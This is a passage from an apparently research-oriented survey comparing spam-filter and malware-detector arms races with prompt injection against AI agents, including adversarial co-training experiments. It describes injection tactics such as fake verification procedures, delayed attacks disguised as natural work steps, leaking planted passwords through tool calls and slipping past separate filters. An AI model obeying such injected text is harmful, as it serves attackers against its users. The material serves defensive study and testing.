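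When the spammer could only add words, the filter's score kept alternating between two values. Good words that the spammer used heavily became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and after the next retraining they were good words again. This is the cycling described in game theory, and a memory of older attacks should help prevent it. Bhuthegowda (2018), in *Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam*, found some support for this in a similar simulation with ten batches of mail. When the spammer removed incriminating words, the best filter was the one trained on all the altered mail so far, not just the latest batch. That test also used only simulated attacks.

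Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, tested their filters on real mail that arrived later. Their game doesn't assume that a spammer's gain equals the filter's loss, since a spammer wants profit, not errors for their own sake. The two sides choose at the same time, and each minimizes its own cost:

filter's cost = average classification error + a penalty for large word weights

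sender's cost = average penalty for looking like spam + a penalty for changing messages

The filter trains on the messages as the sender would alter them. If the two penalties are strong enough, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and the equilibrium filter is the one to deploy. In one solution for an email provider's data, the modelled sender added about 22 words to the average spam message and removed 31. An earlier game, which Brückner and Scheffer published in 2011, lets the sender see the finished filter before responding. This may be the more realistic assumption for a large provider, because spammers could easily open accounts at Hotmail and send themselves test messages until one got through, although Brückner and colleagues call it pessimistic because providers don't publish their filters.

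The experimenters trained on older mail from four collections and tested on later mail in 20 successive periods. An equilibrium version of the support vector machine, a common type of classifier, was significantly better than the ordinary version in 65 periods and significantly worse in 2. It also did better than a filter designed for the worst possible removal of up to 25 words in 57 periods, and worse in 3. The equilibrium filters gained little on a collection that covered only about three months, where the mail had little time to change.

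These are real gains against spammers who did not know about the model, but they shrank as the training sample grew. Computing the equilibrium also took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. Preparing for an attacker worsened performance when no attacker appeared. On the provider's mail, one equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and its ordinary counterpart scored 0.957, on a measure that combines missed spam with false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Even recent training mail gave little indication of how much the modelled sender should be able to change. The ordinary filters in the comparison were not retrained as the mail changed, so the experiment does not show whether equilibrium filters would beat the regular retraining that providers already did.

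Another weakness of testing on stored mail is that it cannot show how spammers will respond to a new filter, because the stored spam was a response to older ones. Hotmail's engineers found that some of their new techniques worked well on a broad range of historical spam, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment.

### Which tricks disappeared

Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labelled by hand, then left the filter unchanged for many months. That worked while few providers used filters. Once filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and started hiding them. One trick was to write letters as HTML character codes, which a mail program displays as normal text but a filter doesn't recognize as words. In 2003 this trick appeared in 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail. Legitimate mail hardly ever encodes ordinary letters, so the trick was easy to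 detect, and by 2004 it had fallen to 0%. Over the same period, a trick that breaks words up with invisible HTML tags grew from 7% to 15%. It has many variants, and some are hard to detect.

Spammers also attacked other parts of the filter. When providers began matching new mail against known spam, spammers randomized their text. They also put the sales pitch in an image hosted on the web, linked to it from the email, and surrounded it with harmless text. Many providers blocked linked images, so spammers attached the images instead. When providers matched the attached images, spammers varied them at random or cut them into pieces that the mail program reassembled. Each defence worked against the trick it targeted, but spammers responded by changing their strategy as well as their wording.

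Sometimes a change in how filters processed messages dealt with many tricks at once. One type of filter compresses each new message twice, once with a model of spam and once with a model of good mail, and picks the class whose model compresses it better. It processes the message as a stream of bits, not as words, so disguising individual words has little effect. In tests in the mid-2000s, it outperformed the usual word-based filters.

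Researchers can follow this process over many years with SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of hand-written rules. Each rule looks for one sign of spam and adds to a message's score. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) tested the rules from six versions, released between 2002 and 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected from 1998 to 2010. Each version's new rules matched less spam after their release, except for one version that was too recent to judge. Every version but the oldest did best, relative to the others, on spam from the year before it came out.

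In 2006, Pu and Webb had described two patterns in the same archive, extinction and co-existence. Spammers abandon some tricks after filters detect them, and keep using others anyway. Guerra and colleagues checked this against the release dates and found many examples of both:

| Sign that the rule looks for | Share of spam before the rule's release | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message identifier | 23% | 1% |
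| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Drug name | 1% | 8% |
| Sending computer that identifies itself by a numeric address | 2% | 9% |

Not every drop in a trick's use is a response to SpamAssassin. Its developers wrote rules for tricks that were common at the time, and a trick at its peak is likely to decline even without a rule against it. Spammers also faced many other filters.

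Old tricks rarely vanished. In 2010, the newest rules were the best match for 60% of spam, and older versions were better for the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on outdated mailing software or still believed the old methods worked. One group of messages, 11% of the archive, got past nearly all the rule sets, and even the most successful set caught only a third of it. Most of these messages dated from before 2002. The likely explanation is that earlier rules nearly eliminated these messages, and developers then removed those rules as useless. This looks like forgetting in a deployed defence. By 2010, the group was growing slightly again. Guerra and colleagues recommend combining old and new filters, much as a hall of fame keeps old opponents in training.

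It is unclear whether spam became harder to detect over these years. In comparisons of old and new learning filters on old and new mail, the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. Yet filters did much better when trained on recent spam than on spam even a few weeks older. Spammers may have been rotating through tricks without getting better overall at evading filters, which would explain both results.

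### Why some defences lasted

Three defences stayed useful while individual rules came and went: judging the sender, retraining quickly on users' reports, and interfering with payment. A common explanation is that lasting defences rest on something spammers cannot cheaply change. Spam is a business, so the argument can be written as a formula:

profit per message sent = d × r × v − c

Here d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r is the share of those that lead to a sale, v is the value of a sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. Suppose one delivered message in 100,000 leads to a $50 sale, and sending a million messages costs $10. The spammer breaks even when d is 2%. A filter that stops 99% of spam makes the campaign unprofitable, even though it lets through 10,000 messages in every million. If another defence raises the cost of sending to $100 per million, the spammer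 needs to get 20% through to break even. A spam defence therefore doesn't have to stop every message, as long as evading it costs the spammer more than the sales bring in.

Sender reputation only partly fits this explanation. Rewriting a message is easier than changing the network that sends it, so providers began to judge the sending computer's internet address. Ramachandran and Feamster's *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers* examined more than 10 million spam messages that one trap received over 18 months. The spammers used botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and also hijacked the routes that direct internet traffic. New addresses were inexpensive, with one botnet operator renting out computers for $3 a month each. Some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before blacklists added it.

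Authentication lets a provider check that a message comes from the domain it names. It doesn't identify spam by itself. When Sender ID, an early scheme, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, because they could register a new domain and authenticate that. But authentication lets legitimate senders build up a good reputation that spammers can't use just by forging the sender's address. New domains are cheap, but it takes years of sending wanted mail to build a comparable reputation. Spammers could still take advantage of another sender's reputation by sending through a trusted service. *Today is my six year mark* (2010), a blog post by a Microsoft spam fighter, named this as one of the two big shifts of the previous six years, with spam going out through Gmail, Yahoo, AOL and Hotmail accounts. The other was the spread of botnets that were hard to shut down.

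The SpamAssassin figures give some support to the explanation that signs of spam persist when they are hard to remove. Spammers can fix a malformed date or a subject line in capitals by editing a template, and both signs became less common. Five of the ten persistent signs that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself, which a spammer who rents a botnet probably has little control over. But illegal characters in a subject line are as easy to remove as capitals, and they became more common. Some signs may persist because they seldom get a message blocked.

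Retraining on users' reports doesn't fit the explanation, because it still relies heavily on words, which are about the easiest thing for a spammer to change. It lasted because providers could easily change their filters too. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to each label a message they had received, and its engineers could train a new filter on over a million messages in about an hour. Researchers also built user feedback into their tests. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) describes a public evaluation that gives filters messages in the order they arrived and accounts for delays in users' corrections.

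Retraining also has a weakness, because spammers can write some of the training data. In experiments on SpamBayes, another free filter, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable by filling those messages with ordinary words, which caused it to mistake legitimate mail for spam.

Payment is the clearest example of something spammers can't easily change. In 2011, Levchenko and colleagues followed links in spam to the shops behind them and bought goods to see which banks handled the money. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. A spammer can replace a blocked domain almost at once, but finding a new bank takes time and money. Pressure on banks can therefore hurt sellers whatever their messages look like. It does nothing against spam that steals passwords, because the victim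 never makes a purchase.

So some of the success came from the difficulty of change, and the rest came from speed. A conserved feature is a property that attackers can't remove without defeating their own purpose. Malware researchers have tested this idea more directly. Spam has conserved features, such as the need to get paid, but the filters that learned from text mostly relied on other features.

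### Spam written by language models

Large providers have since made authentication nearly compulsory. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring it from bulk senders, who must also keep spam complaint rates low and make unsubscribing easy. Microsoft began requiring it from high-volume senders to its consumer mail service in May 2025, and Google stepped up enforcement that November.

Language models have made it much easier to reword spam. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that models wrote about half of the spam that Barracuda detected in April 2025. The sample contained only detected spam, so it can't be used to tell whether model-written spam gets past filters more often. In principle, a spammer can now send a different, fluent message to every recipient, which makes it harder to match messages against known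 spam and removes clues such as bad grammar. Rewriting the text doesn't change the sender's reputation, the link or the payment details, so defences that check more than the wording have become more important.

### Where the comparison with prompt injection breaks down

Spam filters get labels quickly and in enormous numbers. In 2007, a large service such as Hotmail could receive more than a billion spam messages a day, and most people recognize spam when they see it. Prompt injections are much rarer, and the user may never see one. In a covert attack, the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user may have no reason to complain. Developers of AI agents run rapid-response programmes, but they have to find most of the attacks themselves.

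Missing an attack can also do more harm with an agent than with a spam filter. Dalvi and colleagues treated one missed spam message as relatively insignificant, and counted blocking a legitimate message as 10 to 1,000 times as bad. An agent that obeys one injection may send out private files or a resignation letter, and later retraining cannot undo that.

This also changes how often an attacker needs to succeed. If an attempt costs one cent and a success is worth $1,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 100,000 attempts. A filter that stops 99% of spam can ruin a spammer, but an agent that resists 99% of injections would still be very profitable to attack. The attacker can also leave an injection in a comment on a respected website, or in a single email from a colleague's hijacked account, instead of sending it in bulk from an account with a bad reputation.

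## What happened to malware detectors

Several groups of malware researchers trained detectors against an automated attacker that kept finding new attacks, then attacked the same detectors by other means. The record on spam includes no such experiment. The detectors were classifiers that examine a file without running it. Training usually gave them good protection against the attacker used in training, but their protection against other attackers ranged from almost complete to none.

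### Evolving a malicious PDF

*Automatically Evading Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) introduced EvadeML, a program that keeps altering a malicious PDF until a detector classifies it as harmless. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. The malicious PDFs in this experiment exploited flaws in an old version of Acrobat Reader to download more malware.

EvadeML attacked two detectors. PDFrate counts and measures the objects in a file, then gives the file a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 normally counts as malicious. Hidost checks which of 6,087 paths exist in the tree. Its designers built it to resist evasion, and in their strongest test, imitating harmless files raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000.

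EvadeML can see the score a detector gives to any file, but not how the detector works. It starts from one malicious file and proceeds as follows:

1. Make 48 variants by random mutation. Each object has a 10% chance of being deleted, replaced or followed by a new object. The new objects come from harmless PDFs.
2. Open each variant in a virtual machine and check that it still makes the same network requests as the original.
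3. Get the detector's score for each variant that still works.
4. Stop if the detector rates a working variant as harmless. Otherwise, keep the most promising variants, replace broken ones with the original or one of the best so far, and mutate again, for up to 20 generations.

For PDFrate, the measure of promise is

fitness = 0.5 − PDFrate's score, if the file still works

A broken file gets the lowest possible fitness, and a positive fitness means the attack succeeded. EvadeML also saves the sequences of changes that worked or came close, and tries them on the next file.

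Xu and colleagues started with 500 malicious PDFs that both detectors caught, and EvadeML found an evasive version of every one. This took about 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 for Hidost on a single desktop computer. The Hidost result was slightly overstated because of a bug in how EvadeML extracted features. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) found and fixed the bug in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, and the attack then succeeded on 84% of their test files.

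The attacks worked because the detectors relied on incidental features. For one file, inserting some harmless pages cut PDFrate's score from 0.998 to 0.43, mostly because the file now contained fonts. Malware authors seldom include visible text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a PDF without fonts as suspicious, even though the malicious code runs just as well with them.

The experimenters also tested each detector on the files that had evaded the other. Files evolved against Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but files evolved against PDFrate evaded Hidost for only 2. A developer who tested Hidost on saved attacks against PDFrate would have thought it almost perfectly secure, even though a new search could find files that evade it within minutes.

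EvadeML needs the detector's scores to guide its search, but *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) describes a search that needs only the detector's verdict, so hiding the scores isn't enough to prevent evasion. This search counts how many changes it takes to flip the verdict and how many it takes to stop the malware working, then calculates its own score from the two counts.

### Training against EvadeML

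Tong and colleagues then used EvadeML to train detectors. They ran it on 40 malicious files, added the evasive versions to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. With the original Hidost, EvadeML found no more evasions after ten rounds. Its search method stayed the same, but each round it searched for evasions of the latest detector. Earlier evasions stayed in the training data, much as old opponents stay in a hall of fame.

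The test ran EvadeML on 100 other malicious files. ASR here is the share of files for which EvadeML found a version the detector missed. Training cut the ASR from 84% to 4% for the original Hidost, from 98% to 2% for an updated Hidost, and from 98% to 4% for PDFrate. It had almost no effect on accuracy when there was no attack, and a randomly chosen malicious file still scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9% of the time.

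The same detectors were extremely overfitted to the attackers they had been trained against, and did very badly against others. MalGAN, a neural network that learns which features to add to a malicious file, had an attack success rate of 100% in most tests. Reverse mimicry, which inserts malicious code into a harmless PDF instead of disguising a malicious one, also beat most of the detectors.

This result is striking because EvadeML, the training attacker, can add, delete and replace objects, while MalGAN can only add features. Having more moves available did not mean that EvadeML tried every kind of attack they allowed. One likely reason is that EvadeML stops at the first version that works, so the detector mostly trains on the evasions that are easiest to find.

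### Holding the essential features fixed

A cheaper kind of training attack skips the PDF altogether. A detector sees a file as a list of numbers x, so a simplified attacker can edit the list directly and look for the x that minimizes

f(x) + λ × (squared distance between x and the original list)

Here f(x) is the detector's maliciousness score, and λ sets the penalty for making changes. The formula doesn't require the edited list to correspond to working malware. The attacker might "evade" detection by deleting the malicious script, and training on that example would do little to help the detector catch real attacks.

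Tong and colleagues dealt with this by identifying the conserved features, here the ones the malware needs to work. An algorithm found 8 among the original Hidost's 6,087 features, 7 among the updated version's 961, and 4 among the 135 in a version of PDFrate that records only whether each feature is zero. The conserved features include paths to the script that runs when the file opens. The simplified attacker could then change anything except them.

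| Training attacks | EvadeML's ASR per file, original Hidost | EvadeML's ASR per file, updated Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 98% |
| EvadeML | 4% | 2% |
| Simplified attacks | 38% | 30% |
| Simplified attacks, conserved features fixed | 13% | 0% |

The detectors in the bottom row generalized best, even though they never trained on a real evasive PDF. MalGAN's attack success rate (ASR) against them was 0% in every test. The tradeoff was slightly worse detection at very low false-alarm rates, especially for the updated Hidost.

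Conserved features alone did not make a good detector. One that used only the original Hidost's eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware and flagged 4% of harmless files, which can also contain scripts. When the experimenters used a standard statistical method to choose the eight most useful features, only three of those chosen were conserved.

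Attackers can hide even a conserved feature from a detector. The PDF format allows an alternative spelling for object names, which PDF readers recognize but PDFrate's feature extractor did not. Malware could therefore keep the script it needed while avoiding the spelling that PDFrate detected. An attack based on this flaw had an ASR of 100% against a PDFrate detector that used only conserved features. The ASR was 2% against a PDFrate detector trained on simplified attacks that kept conserved features fixed, because that detector could also use the other features.

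Reverse mimicry exposed a similar gap in both versions of Hidost by placing scripts on paths that those detectors did not examine. Training with conserved features helped against this attack but did not stop it.

### Guarantees and their limits

Tong and colleagues found that adversarial training added few false alarms, but others had seen it add many. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier attempts that raised the share of harmless files flagged to as much as 85% for PDFs and 67% for Android apps. Evasive malware resembles harmless files, so a detector trained on it without any limit may start flagging harmless files too.

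Chen and colleagues therefore limited how far the training attacker could go. They divided the PDF tree into 42 main branches and considered every possible insertion or deletion within any one of them. The branch for pages alone allows 2^1,195 combinations of features. Nobody could generate them all, but a mathematical analysis of the neural network can calculate an upper bound on its loss over the whole set. Training then minimizes

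loss on the original file + upper bound on the loss over all permitted changes

Because the permitted changes are precisely defined, this comes close to the worst-case goal that is out of reach for prompt injection. For 91.86% of malicious test files, the analysis proved that no insertion within a single branch could make the detector miss them, and for 99.68% it proved the same for deletions.

Chen and colleagues also trained a detector in the usual way on examples of insertions and deletions. An attack limited to insertions in one branch failed on 84.6% of files, but the analysis couldn't guarantee the detector's classification of any of them.

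Training a detector against insertions alone reduced the share of files with guaranteed protection against deletions to 46%, compared with 90% for an ordinary detector. Training against both kinds of change removed this trade-off.

The detectors then faced attackers that could ignore the limits. One was an improved EvadeML and another was reverse mimicry.

| Detector | Harmless files flagged | Feature changes needed for EvadeML to beat every file | ASR of reverse mimicry, per file |
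|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.07% | 133 | 100% |
| Usual adversarial training | 0.15% | 252 | 100% |
| Guarantee for one branch | 0.56% | 475 | 100% |
| Guarantee that also covers insertions anywhere | 1.89% | Did not beat every file | 49.2% |

The guarantee for one branch made it harder for EvadeML to succeed but didn't stop it, and gave no protection against reverse mimicry. The broader guarantee worked better, but a version of EvadeML designed to counter it raised the attack success rate to 56% after three weeks. Out of ten million harmless documents, the ordinary detector would wrongly flag about 7,000, and the detector with the broadest guarantee would wrongly flag about 189,000.

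Another of the detectors was designed so that adding content to a file could never make it look safer, which ruled out good-word attacks. EvadeML beat it by moving the malicious code to a different trigger point in the PDF, which took at most ten feature changes.

### Training on several attackers

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues studied a neural network that detects malware from the raw bytes of Windows programs. They used three attacks, each of which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Displacement moves blocks of instructions elsewhere and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. In-place replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones or reorders them. Padding adds bytes that never run to the end of the program. All three attacks use the detector's gradient to choose the changes that should lower its maliciousness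 score the most.

Attacks like these are so slow to generate that a single pass of training on in-place replacement would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues made the code faster, limited the training attacks to a few rounds of changes, and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel, which cut the time to between one and ten days. They then tested the detectors against full-strength attacks on 100 new malicious programs. The results for displacement and in-place replacement training are averages over several settings.

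| Training attacks | ASR of displacement | ASR of in-place replacement | ASR of padding | Ordinary malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| In-place replacement | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Padding | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The last column gives results at a fixed false alarm rate of 0.1%, so any harm from training appears as missed malware. When trained on all three attacks, the detector missed about 9% of ordinary malware, up from 4%.

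Training on displacement helped against in-place replacement and padding, but training on in-place replacement hardly helped against displacement or padding. Lucas and colleagues attribute some of the transfer to shared methods, such as inserting runs of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, which both displacement and padding do. Training on all three attacks protected well against each, which supports the case for a varied attacker population, although the test attacks were only stronger versions of those in training.

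The detectors were also tested on programs altered in unfamiliar ways, such as by renaming or adding sections. The detector trained on all three attacks caught 49% of these programs, compared with 23% for the original detector. The training therefore helped against attacks it had not included, but just over half of the altered programs still got through.

Stronger training attacks did not always help. Training on displacement attacks that added only 1% extra bytes protected against larger attacks about as well as training on the larger ones did. Adding larger padding attacks to the padding training left the detector catching only 17% of ordinary malware, and the attack success rate (ASR) of padding rose to 94%. Training on random displacement, a weak and unguided attack, cut the ASR only from 90% to 78%, while training on gradient-guided displacement cut it to 13%.

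Lucas and colleagues also tested a shortcut that resembles Tong and colleagues' simplified attacks. It changes the most influential bytes even if the program no longer runs. Training with this shortcut reduced the ASR of all three attacks, but displacement still succeeded 67% of the time, and the detector caught only 86% of ordinary malware. Lucas, Lin and colleagues start from this shortcut in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a follow-up on cutting training time, but acknowledge that it was much less effective than training on real attacks. In the PDF experiments, much of the benefit of simplified attacks came from ruling out changes that would have disabled the malware, so such attacks don't generalize better just because they are simple.

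### How people evade detectors

In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight used a good-word attack to get past a commercial malware detector made by Cylance. They studied the product, found that it was biased in favour of a particular video game, and appended text from the game to malicious files. The same text worked on most of the several hundred files they tried, so they did not need a separate search for each one.

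The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) began the same year. Contestants had to get working malware past three detectors whose details they could inspect. In 2020 contestants also built the defences, and attackers could only submit files and see the results. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) describe in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* how their team beat every model in both years. In the second contest, they encoded the malicious program and hid it inside another program, so that it no longer looked like malware to a detector that reads raw bytes.

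Neither of these attacks resembles a long series of small changes to one file. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that this is typical, and that people who attack machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. They could not identify a single real attacker who had used gradients, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Such attackers may still exist, since a defender sees the finished file and rarely learns how someone made it. But real attackers usually have less access to the detector than simulated ones, and more freedom to change their whole approach.

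*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. It also argues that defences against gradient attacks achieve little in this field for the resources they require.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to choose which parts of a file to change. The paper acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes instead, but assumes the attacker would otherwise search in much the same way. That assumption is reasonable for attackers who make small edits, but it leaves out those who hide one program inside another, as the MLSEC winners did.

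### Testing on later malware

A detector can also fail when no one has targeted it, because malware changes over time. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They retested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

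Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1 on both.

| How the experimenters divided the apps | Drebin's F1 | MaMaDroid's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

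Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of nearly every family in both the training set and the test set, so the detector only has to recognize relatives of malware it was trained on. In real use, new families keep appearing. The middle row involves a different mistake. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can score well by identifying which version of Android's programming interface an app uses.

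The proportion of malware in the test also affects precision and F1. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, for a precision of 64% and an F1 of 0.71. If 900 of the 1,000 are malicious, the same detector has a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.89. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

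Pendlebury and colleagues therefore set three rules. All training apps must be older than all test apps, malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware. They also proposed measuring performance month by month and averaging it over the test period:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of (f(k) + f(k + 1))/2

Here f(k) is the F1 score in month k, and N is the number of months. Over two years, a deep-learning detector had the highest average, 0.64, although Drebin did better in the first few months. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the published scores.

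Periodic retraining helps, but an extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time. These tests also don't isolate the cause of the decline, because apps and Android itself were changing while some malware authors were probably responding to detectors.

### From malware to prompt injection

The lessons about testing carry over most directly to prompt injection. If a developer generates a million injections with one attacker and sets aside a random tenth for testing, the test set will contain close relatives of the training attacks, just as a random split of malware samples puts members of the same family in both sets. Holding out whole strategies, or all attacks after a certain date, makes the test harder and more realistic. The test also needs attackers that search differently from the one used in training, because rerunning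 EvadeML on new files did not show how a detector would perform against MalGAN. It also needs a realistic share of harmless text, since most of what an agent reads contains no injection.

The limits on mutating malware apply less to prompt injections. A mutated malicious program must still run, and EvadeML spent most of its computing time checking that it did. An injection has no file format to preserve, so an attacker can translate it, spread it over several paragraphs or turn it into a story, as long as the model still follows it. This much wider range of variation makes it harder to find a feature of the text that every injection must keep.

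However an attacker words an injection, it still has to make the agent take the action the attacker wants. An injection meant to get a resignation letter sent, for example, has to make the agent send an email. But harmless tasks also involve sending email, just as harmless PDFs contain scripts, so the action alone does not identify an attack.

An agent also differs from a malware detector because it both reads the input and acts on it. A detector only inspects the file, and a separate program such as Acrobat Reader runs it. If the detector misses a malicious PDF, Acrobat is still vulnerable. An agent that has learned to ignore injected instructions doesn't need to recognize the attack, because the injection no longer works on it. In this respect, hardening an agent is more like repairing the PDF reader than improving the detector. Putting a separate filter in front of the agent recreates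 the situation that EvadeML exploited, because the attacker can look for text that passes the filter and still works on the agent.

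## Small experiments that train attacker and defender together

Several research groups have trained injection attackers and agents together on open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, far below the scale at which Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red. Models this small take little enough compute to train in several versions, so the groups could compare the same agent with and without an evolving attacker, or freeze one side and watch the other improve.

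### Three training games

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, as attacker and defender. The defender carries out tasks in seven simulated settings, such as banking, travel and shopping, and the attacker can write in certain places in the material the defender reads. Each time the defender reaches one of these places, the attacker writes a new injection based on the defender's visible actions so far and its own earlier attempts in the same task.

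In one shopping task, the defender ignored the first injection and decided to search more broadly. The next injection described the search results as incomplete and the full catalogue as available only through a verification procedure, whose steps served the attacker. Feedback on the defender's responses raised the success rate of one version of the attacker from 29.6% to 38.8% against an untrained defender.

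The rewards depend on how the whole task ends:

| Outcome | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attack failed, user's task completed | 0.05 | 1 |
| Attack failed, user's task not completed | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Attack succeeded, whether or not the user's task was completed | 1 | −1 |

The attacker gets the 0.05 only if all its injections had the required format. Unlike the product reward that He and colleagues used, this scheme penalizes obeying the attacker more than freezing. Averaged over many tasks,

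defender's reward = 1.2 × safe completion − 0.8 × ASR − 0.2

where safe completion is the share of tasks in which the defender does what the user asked and nothing for the attacker. A defender that always freezes averages −0.2, and one that always obeys averages −1.

Zhang and colleagues keep pools of past opponents for both roles to guard against forgetting and cycling. The current attacker faces the current defender in 40% of the attacked training tasks. The current defender faces a past attacker in 25%, the current attacker faces a past defender in another 25%, and the defender faces fixed attack templates in the remaining 10%. Each pool holds at most four past versions, and selection favours versions that earned high rewards.

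In the supervised stage that follows, the co-trained attackers target two much larger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the experimenters keep the runs in which the larger model finished the user's task safely. The small defender then learns to imitate 5,760 of these runs. In most of them, the larger model had read an injection.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, ARLAS, in which a web agent is given made-up private information, such as a password. The attacker adds an injection to the page at every step and wins if the agent puts any of this information into a tool call. The agent trains against attackers drawn at random from all past versions, while the attacker always faces the newest agent.

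Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, use a search instead of a trained attacker. A fixed model, GLM-5.2, writes the injections, and the search decides what to ask it for. The search runs through a tree of choices: the step at which the injection appears, the method it uses, and its exact text. It prefers attacks that work after a delay, meaning that the agent carries on normally for several steps before doing anything for the attacker. At each fork it takes the branch with the highest score:

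score = (successes / tries) × average delay + 1.414 × √(ln(tries at the fork) / tries)

The delay is a fraction of the length of the run, and the last term favours branches with few tries. Suppose two branches have had ten tries each. One succeeded six times with an average delay of 0.1, which gives 0.06 before the last term. The other succeeded four times with an average delay of 0.5, which gives 0.20. The search continues with the second branch.

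Yang and colleagues chose delay because of a test on existing defences. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the attacker's request looked like a natural part of the work and came after several reasonable steps. They did not change the goal, the position of the injection or the tool the attacker wanted the agent to use.

| Defence | ASR per scenario, original attacks | ASR per scenario, rewritten attacks |
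|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign, a hardened model | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard, a filter on what the agent reads | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard, a check on each step the agent proposes | 8.3% | 54.2% |

The rewritten attacks are few and static, but they differ from the originals in little besides attack strategy, and every defence did much worse against them. The low attack success rate (ASR) on the original attacks was therefore partly due to how conspicuous those attacks were.

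CoDeL's defender is scored at every step by language models acting as judges. Resisting the injection earns 2 points, and serving the attacker costs 8. Advancing the user's task earns 1.2 points, and wasting the step costs 2.5. Following a suspicious instruction therefore brings 3.2 points if it is harmless and −10.5 if it is an attack, while declining and stopping brings −0.5 in both cases. If p is the chance of an attack, the two choices are equally good when

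3.2 × (1 − p) − 10.5 × p = −0.5

which gives p = 27%. Above that, stopping is better than complying. An agent that ignores the injection and continues with the user's task does better than either, because it earns 3.2 points even when there is an attack.

### What the evolving attacker adds

Zhang and colleagues compared their defender with versions that lacked parts of the training. They tested each version on 168 cases with fixed attack templates and 1,187 cases with an adaptive attacker, and repeated the tests three times. Attack success rates (ASR) are shares of cases.

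| Training of the defender | ASR, fixed templates | ASR, adaptive attacker | Safe completion, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed templates | 5.0% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training without past opponents | 4.6% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training with past opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, followed by the supervised stage | 0.4% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

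The three middle rows score almost the same against the fixed templates, since the gap between 5.0% and 4.4% is a single case out of 168. They differ modestly against the adaptive attacker. Training on fixed templates lowered the adaptive ASR by about 10 percentage points, making the attacker evolve lowered it by another 3, and adding past opponents lowered it by 2 more. The supervised stage then lowered it by nearly 26.

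Even the 5 points from co-evolution are uncertain. The three repetitions reran the tests, not the training, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. The middle versions also had different numbers of training updates (240, 550 and 430). In a separate comparison of the pools, the ASR was 28.5% with no past opponents, 28.0% with past attackers only, 27.6% with past defenders only and 26.4% with both. The order is what game theory would suggest, but the four results differ by at most about 2 points.

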